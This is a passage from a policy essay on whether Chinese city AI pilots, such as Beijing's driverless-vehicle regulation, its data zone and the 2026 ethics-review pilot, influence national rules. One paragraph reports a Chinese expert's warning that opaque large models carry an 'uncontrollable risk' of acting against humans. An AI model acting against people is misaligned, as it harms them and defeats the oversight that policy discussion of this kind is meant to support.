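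That reply works for driverless cars, whose crashes are public and produce police reports. It is much weaker for an algorithm that screens job applicants. An applicant whom the algorithm unfairly rejects may never find out, so the city receives no complaint and the ministry learns nothing from the case. The city would have to look for such harms itself, and a promotion law gives it little reason to do so. Angela Zhang's criticism therefore seems right about the current laws, though it does not show that local trials cannot protect people.

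### Cities as judges of their own trials

A city that has put money into AI companies may also be a poor judge of their products. Shenzhen, for instance, planned an AI and robotics fund and offered to subsidise companies' computing. Suppose a company it supports tests a care robot that drops a patient. The officials who report on the test may work for the same government that would lose money and be somewhat embarrassed if the company failed.

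This closeness extends beyond Shenzhen. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) argue that both central and local governments in China take a "subtle and collaborative approach" to AI, contrary to the usual picture of a top-down system that leaves companies little agency. Their description is persuasive, but the collaboration they describe makes the conflict of interest worse, because a local government that shares in a project has more to lose from a bad result than one that only gives orders.

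Research on the pilot zones suggests what many observers count as success. In *城市数智化发展与企业新质生产力*, Ren Yuxin and He Zhengchu (2025) used the approval of national AI pilot zones as a natural experiment. Using data on 2,860 listed companies from 2016 to 2022, they compared changes at companies in cities that became zones with changes at companies elsewhere, allowing for the different approval dates. Companies in the zones gained in "new quality productive forces", the official Chinese term for productivity based on advanced technology.

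Ren and He traced the gains to increased government digital subsidies, a concentration of skilled workers, companies' own digital transformation and more efficient supply chains. The effect was stronger in high-tech industries and in places with a better business environment. These findings may be good evidence for industrial policy, but they don't show whether the zones found better rules. A city could make the same gains while ignoring every complaint about safety. Because subsidies account for part of the gains, a poorer city that copied the policies without the money should expect less.

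The strongest defence of the cities is that covering up a fault could hurt them. An investor in a dangerous care robot will suffer when the robot reaches a thousand hospitals, and a city that wants to sell its products to the rest of China needs other cities to trust its tests. Local officials also know the companies well and may get information that a distant regulator could not. But this defence holds only if the fault comes to light while the same officials are still in office to take the blame.

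It would be better for someone else to judge the results. Zeng, Liang and Zhang Hui recommend something like this in their discussion of American self-regulation, where they warn of "regulatory capture", in which the regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. They want audit or certification standards and an assessment of how well self-management works. This approach would also suit a city. Its industry bureau could choose the robots and pay for the trial, while an independent hospital or university recorded the injuries and published the results, including unfavorable ones. Liang has not proposed this for cities, but it follows naturally from what he and his co-authors propose for companies.

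### Risks that spread beyond the city

Even a city that runs its pilot honestly cannot contain every kind of harm. In the CGTN interview, Liang called the inner workings of large AI models a "black box". He saw an "uncontrollable risk" that AI might act against human beings, because science cannot yet explain its emergent abilities. He compared reasoning with such a system to telling a monkey what to do. Since people cannot communicate with it, he said, they can only put it in a zoo or impose restrictions.

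A local trial is a reasonable way to contain the risks of a delivery robot, because the robot is in one place. If it keeps knocking people over, the city can remove it from the building, and people in other cities, such as Chengdu, are no worse off. But a language model can run in thousands of places at once, and when its developer publishes the model's files, anyone can copy them. A city that finds a dangerous fault in such a model can stop its own hospitals from using it, but it cannot recall the copies.

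Zeng, Liang and Zhang Hui counted about 45 models worldwide with more than ten billion parameters, 15 of them open source. Open models have spread much more widely since then, and people can adapt them to write scam messages or malicious software. The three concluded that no single institution has the jurisdiction or capacity to deal with mass-produced falsehoods and hate speech. They also argued that the traditional method of judging risk by specific scenario no longer works for general-purpose models, because nobody can list all the scenarios in advance.

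This last claim seems to conflict with Liang's praise for a scenario-based approach in 2026. The two are compatible if scenario rules cover the use of AI and separate rules cover the models themselves. A hospital would then have to show that its chatbot gives safe advice, and the developer would have to show that the underlying model doesn't help people make malware. Liang does not make this distinction in his reported statements, but his position is hard to make consistent without it.

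Luo and Hong's sandbox might make it possible to test generative AI on a small scale, since it would restrict the time, the setting and the users. This can work if the developer tests a model before releasing it. But the test is then contained because the model is unreleased, not because of the city's borders, and the developer could run the same test anywhere. If the model is already public, the sandbox contains only one use of it.

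Rare harms are also hard to find in a small trial. Suppose a chatbot gives lethal advice once in every million conversations. A hospital trial with 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching a case. To have a 95% chance, the hospital would need about three million conversations. If the chatbot is then used nationwide for 100 million conversations, it will give lethal advice about 100 times.

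Robots may not stay in the safe category either. In their draft, Liang's institute and Alibaba warn that large models could bring unpredictable and even catastrophic risks when developers connect them to the physical world, for example through self-driving cars and robots. If 50,000 delivery robots run on the same model, one faulty update could affect all of them overnight, and a trial of the previous version in a single office tower would not have revealed the fault.

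Liang looks to international cooperation to manage risks of this kind. He wrote in China Daily that no country can manage AI's risks alone and supported a global forum within the UN framework. In the interview with CGTN, he asked why countries that agreed on nuclear arms control during the Cold War could not do the same for AI. At the 2026 conference, he welcomed open-source AI as a help to innovation but said it required stronger governance capacity, without saying who should have that capacity. A city can help by reporting faults quickly to national regulators, but only those regulators can order a developer to withdraw a model across the country, and they have no power over copies abroad.

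## From local trials to national rules, 2025 and 2026

A local trial can come before a national rule without having influenced it. The ministry may already have been drafting the rule, or the city and the ministry may both have copied another country. Influence is better supported if a national document credits the trial, or if a clause that a city invented later appears in a national rule. By this standard, there is less evidence that Chinese cities have shaped national AI rules than one might expect from the number of pilots.

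### Driverless vehicles in Beijing

In 2017 Beijing issued China's first rules for testing driverless vehicles on public roads, according to Yu, Zhu and Zheng in *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing*. The rules covered the vehicles, the companies, the people supervising the tests and liability for accidents. Baidu got the first permits and began testing in the suburb of Yizhuang. In 2021 the city set up a policy zone, where it later allowed paid rides and highway tests and recognised test results from other places. By the end of 2023, 38 companies had driven 38.93 million kilometres in tests.

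All this rested on policy documents from city departments. Yu and his co-authors doubt that such documents can properly impose duties, and think they give investors little protection in court. The city's industry bureau therefore drafted a regulation, *北京市自动驾驶汽车条例* (2024), which the Beijing Municipal People's Congress passed on 31 December 2024 and which took effect in April 2025. The legislature's affairs commission said the regulation consolidated Beijing's practical experience, as Chen Chao (2024) reported in *北京市通过自动驾驶汽车条例,2025年4月起施行*, so the trials did shape a binding local rule.

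The regulation covers vehicles at Level 3 and above, according to Xinhua's *Beijing Passes Regulations to Support, Govern Autonomous Driving Technologies* (2025). A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions, but a person must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car can drive within its operating area without anyone ready to take over.

A driverless taxi company must go through several stages (Articles 24 to 27). It first applies to the industry bureau for road tests, and if these go well it can carry passengers in a "demonstration". It then applies for a safety assessment by an expert panel or an approved testing body. If it passes, it gets number plates and asks the transport department for permission to run a pilot service. To get this permission, it must show that it can bear liability and has qualified safety staff. A company that runs the service without this permission loses its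 earnings and may be fined 30,000 to 100,000 yuan (Article 44).

In October 2025 Beijing issued trial measures for the safety assessment, according to Zhao Wei, Cui Fucheng and Liu Chuntao in *中国自动驾驶规模化应用蓝皮书（2026）*, an industry report from September 2026. Beijing's scheme is much closer to a working sandbox than the clause in Shanghai's AI regulation requiring officials to explore one.

The text changed in two important ways before it passed. The final version added a chapter on penalties, which the consultation draft of June 2024 lacked. It also dropped a rule on accidents that Yu and colleagues praised. Under that rule, if the automated system was driving, the car's owner or manager would compensate the victim and could then recover the money from the manufacturer. The final version leaves accidents to the police under national provisions (Article 31), probably because Beijing lacks Shenzhen's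 special power to depart from national law.

For the same reason, Beijing residents can use a self-driving car privately only if it is in the official product catalogue and meets national conditions (Article 30), whereas Shenzhen has its own catalogue. Beijing also cannot change the rules for compulsory car insurance, which generally does not cover people inside the insured car, even if software is driving.

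### The case for legislating locally first

Yu and colleagues think a national law on driverless vehicles would be premature. Ride-hailing companies expanded aggressively before the government regulated them, so officials had plenty of experience to draw on. Driverless cars have spread more cautiously and produced few legal disputes. A national law would also affect traffic, insurance, product quality and criminal law at once. A city can act faster, and its mistakes do less damage. The article cites electric bicycles as a precedent, because Jiangsu and Zhejiang provinces wrote rules for them without a comprehensive national law.

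They also argue that cities that legislate first and regulate leniently will attract companies. This may be true, but a city competing for Baidu's investment also has a motive to judge Baidu's cars safe. According to a disclosure in the article, it came partly out of research projects funded by Baidu and Huawei, which both stand to gain from lenient local rules.

Local legislation does not always produce useful experience either. Yu and colleagues consider the vehicle regulations of Suzhou, Wuxi and Hangzhou too general to have taught legislators much. They also criticize the differences between the liability rules in Shenzhen and Shanghai's Pudong district. In Shenzhen, the driver is liable if there is one, and otherwise the owner or manager is. In Pudong, which regulates only fully driverless vehicles, the company that owns the vehicle is liable first.

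Yu and colleagues see this as a threat to the unity of the legal system. But the difference is useful for an experiment, because someone could compare how quickly victims in each place get their money.

### What the road trials measured

An article in Beihang University's social science journal, *基于技术社会实验的自动驾驶伦理风险生成与治理* (2026), argues that driverless vehicles have forced society to become a laboratory, and that existing sandboxes cope poorly with real conditions. It traces the ethical risks to slow regulation, misleading marketing and conflicts over permission to use the roads. It proposes treating the technology's introduction openly as a social experiment, in which evaluators would measure public acceptance as well as technical performance, and the people affected would take part.

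Part of this criticism does not fit Beijing, where companies have tested on public roads since 2018. But the article is right about measurement, because a total of 38.93 million kilometres does not measure how many cyclists had to brake. Under Article 34 of Beijing's regulation, the industry bureau leads an annual public report on traffic efficiency, travel habits, the car industry and technology. The listed topics do not include accidents or complaints, though the bureau may add others.

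Zhao and colleagues describe bigger gaps nationwide. China has no uniform national rules for admitting, operating and supervising Level 4 vehicles, and enforcement varies considerably between regions. Most cities have no technical platform for monitoring the vehicles, so they struggle to check whether companies are hiding accidents. Standards for evaluating tests on open roads barely exist. These admissions are striking because the report's supporters include the operator of Beijing's driverless vehicle zone, the carmaker Changan and Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for self-driving cars.

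Zhao and colleagues report that in Yizhuang, Beijing, connecting vehicles to roadside sensors and a cloud platform reduced collision risk per 10,000 kilometres by 23%, and better traffic signals reduced delays and queues by 30%. They do not explain how these figures were calculated.

An official from the Beijing zone told them that the leading companies' Level 4 vehicles cause about one accident every 300,000 to 400,000 kilometres. At that rate, test vehicles would have caused 150 to 200 accidents over the 60 million kilometres of testing in Yizhuang. A public record of these accidents would be very useful to national rule-makers, especially because Yu and colleagues give the shortage of accident disputes as a reason to delay a national law. But according to Zhao and colleagues, Chinese companies, unlike the American company Waymo, generally do not publish regular safety reports.

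Other faults appear only in large deployments. In Wuhan, a system failure stopped nearly a hundred of Baidu's driverless taxis at once. The same failure in a trial of five cars would have caused only minor disruption, and regulators might have learned little from it.

The trials are still growing. Beijing's digital economy plan, *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划*, would expand the area with smart-city and connected-vehicle systems from 600 square kilometres in 2025 to 2,260 in 2030.

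### Whether the trials changed national vehicle rules

National rules have often followed soon after local ones.

| | Beijing | National government |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | First road-test rules (2017) | Road-test rules from three ministries (2018) |
| 2021 | Policy zone (April) | Test rules extended to demonstrations with passengers and freight (July) |
| 2023–2024 | Draft regulation (June 2024) | Pilot for approving Level 3 and 4 vehicles (November 2023) |
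| 2025 | Regulation takes effect (April) | First two Level 3 models approved, with conditions (December) |
| 2026 | Connected-vehicle systems cover 600 square kilometres | Mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4 (July) |

Wang and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that city trials informed national policy, and write that Shenzhen's vehicle regulation significantly influenced later rules. They may be right, but their evidence mostly shows the order of events. They say the early rules in Beijing and Shanghai ran "in parallel" with the national rules of 2018, and they trace no national clause to a city's rules.

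The most plausible case of national learning from local trials is a December 2023 transport ministry guideline, which allows staff to supervise fully driverless vehicles remotely in designated areas. Beijing and Wuhan have run vehicles this way. The guideline would be a real case of such learning if the ministry relied on the two cities' safety records, but Wang and colleagues do not show that it did.

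The government wanted cities to play this role. Yu and colleagues cite a national transport plan from November 2021 that encouraged local legislation as a way to gain experience for national law. But they too describe Beijing's contribution to national law mainly as something for the future.

The link between trials and national decisions is clearest in a pilot that the ministries designed themselves. In November 2023 four ministries launched the pilot for approving Level 3 and 4 vehicles, and in June 2024 they chose nine groups of companies to take part. In December 2025 the industry ministry gave conditional approval to one model from Changan and one from BAIC. The pilot led directly to this national decision, which applied only to those two models and was not a general rule.

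In July 2026, the government published the general rule, a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It requires these systems to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. To apply it, regulators need comparable accident data on human drivers and automated systems. Local trials could supply that data if cities counted accidents in the same way. Zhao and colleagues do not say which trial results, if any, went into the standard.

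Zhao and colleagues recommend turning sandbox supervision, technical monitoring and accident classification into uniform national rules, so these local methods had not yet become national by September 2026.

They contradict themselves on liability. In one chapter they write that revisions to the liability and insurance rules have settled the main disputes, and in another that accident victims still lack a clear legal basis for establishing who is responsible. The second account is more convincing because, by their own description, the national traffic law still assumes a human driver. Shenzhen had a rule for driverless cars in 2022, but four years later there was still no national equivalent.

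Wang and colleagues' other case, financial AI, is weaker evidence for local trials. Automated investment advisers appeared in China in 2014, and many failed after 2016. Regulators eventually shut down nearly all those run by third parties and restricted those run by banks. The regulators learned from experience with a lightly regulated market, and Wang and colleagues do not mention a city that tested the stricter rules first.

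### Beijing's data zone and AI training base

Beijing's data pilot zone opened on 10 November 2023, with a planned area of 68 square kilometres and ten policy measures to test, according to China Daily's *Beijing builds data infrastructure pilot zone* (2023). The city hoped to copy the measures that worked. The zone has a training base where AI developers can get data.

In *Healthcare AI 2025*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, call the zone and the base China's first successful AI regulatory sandbox and think the model may spread nationwide. They say the scheme gives developers of large language models computing power, data and help with compliance. These services are valuable, but a company can receive all of them without a regulator relaxing any rule.

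In 2024 Tongzhou district published draft measures for its part of the zone, *北京市通州区关于加快推进北京数据基础制度先行区高质量发展的若干措施*. To try out services using the district's tourism, culture and finance data, a company would have to be registered and pay tax there, be on a "whitelist" and have its application approved under Beijing's sandbox mechanism. The clause setting this out does not name a rule to be relaxed, fix a time limit or require anyone to publish the results.

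One suggested use is filling in missing identity details for people who have left their information on websites. A privacy regulator might learn something from a trial of this, but the trial might also do harm, for example if a company matched the records wrongly and sent one person's debt notice to another. The district cannot waive the national law on personal information, so the company would still have to follow it. The sandbox instead gives the company access to data that its competitors may not have.

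A 2025 notice, *数据“首开放”奖励申报说明*, offers up to 500,000 yuan to a company that opens an AI training dataset to the public for the first time, through either the base or a national collection. Applicants have to report the dataset's size, quality, users and effects. Officials can learn from these reports which datasets are popular, but not whether a privacy rule is too strict or too weak. Draft rules from September 2025, *关于支持北京城市副中心数据产业高质量发展的实施细则*, offer up to 20 million yuan for data infrastructure. Neither these documents nor the lawyers connect the sandbox to a change in any national rule.

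A separate Beijing scheme does give companies relief from a national procedure. In August 2024 the city issued a "negative list" for its free trade zone, which covers data that companies must put through official checks, contract filings or certification before sending it abroad. Companies can export data outside the list without these steps. Duan Zhichao and colleagues (2024), in *千山叠璋，百川赴海*, count 23 business scenarios and 198 data fields on the list, in five sectors including AI training data.

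Beijing's 2026 municipal rules on data exports, *数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）*, extend the scheme to a wider area. Their first article lists copying the free trade zone's "mature experience" as one of their purposes. The accounts of the national vehicle rules include no such explicit credit, but here Beijing is crediting its own zone.

### The ethics review pilot of 2026

For AI ethics, the national rule came first. Trial measures on ethics review took effect in March 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Under the measures, most organisations review their AI projects through their own ethics committees. Outside experts may also have to review riskier projects, such as systems that can influence human behaviour or act with great autonomy where safety is at stake. The measures provide for a national registration platform and centres that help with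 reviews.

The industry ministry then announced a six-month pilot of the measures from 1 June, as MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) reported. The pilot requires companies and research institutions in key industries to carry out ethics reviews, and covers the provinces with the ministry's innovation and application pilot zones.

The aim of the pilot is to find practical ways to review projects and support the reviewers, according to China Daily's *Pilot AI boundaries leave room for innovation* (2026). The article is an interview with Zeng Tieyong, who directs a centre for mathematical AI at Beijing Normal-Hong Kong Baptist University. Zeng expected clear limits to give companies more room to innovate, and thought the pilot was meant to produce approaches that the rest of the country could copy.

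The six-month pilot started in June and was due to end on 30 November. It began too late to shape the measures that took effect in March, but it could still shape their revision, because they are a trial version.

How often committees rejected or changed projects, and what a review cost a company with ten employees, would be better measures of success than the number of completed reviews, because a committee that approves everything can complete many. The ministry could also have a company's own committee and outside experts review the same projects. If the outside experts rejected a fifth of the projects the companies had approved, the case for relying on internal committees would look much weaker.

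Publishing cases would itself be an advance, since Liang and his co-authors found none from the companies they looked at in 2024. But provinces with a strong AI industry will recruit reviewers more easily than other provinces.

### Plans for a national AI law

China still has no general AI law. The National People's Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft, according to The Legal 500. Regulators have meanwhile kept adding rules for particular technologies, including rules on labelling AI-generated content in 2025 and on AI companions in 2026.

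The Legal 500 attributes each set of rules to a new technology and the worries it caused, and does not mention city trials. This is unsurprising for chatbots, which can reach the whole country on the day they launch. The cities' general AI regulations would have given the national drafters little help, since Wang and colleagues found that such rules mostly repeat existing provisions.

Two groups of scholars have written their own draft AI laws. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led one that would create a dedicated AI regulator and license high-risk activities. Scholars at China University of Political Science and Law wrote another, with obligations that depend on risk and fuller liability rules. Wang and colleagues consider the first more centralised and precautionary and the second more flexible, and they recommend legislating in phases and using local experiments. Either draft would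 require evidence about which uses of AI deserve the strictest rules, and cities could provide some of it.

The legislature's staff seem to lean towards a flexible approach. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reported in April on an article by Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission. The article built on a 2024 speech, and MLex found in it both new priorities and continuity with earlier policy. It does not commit the legislature to anything, but it indicates how people close to the drafting are thinking.

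A tailored approach would suit local trials better than a single comprehensive code, because a finding about driverless taxis could go into traffic law without waiting for legislators to agree about chatbots. The revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which was already on the national legislative agenda in 2024, will be a good test of whether local trials influence national law. If the new law makes the owner or manager of a driverless car liable, as Shenzhen did in 2022, that will be strong evidence of the city's influence. The evidence would be stronger if the drafters explained how accident victims had fared under Shenzhen's rule.
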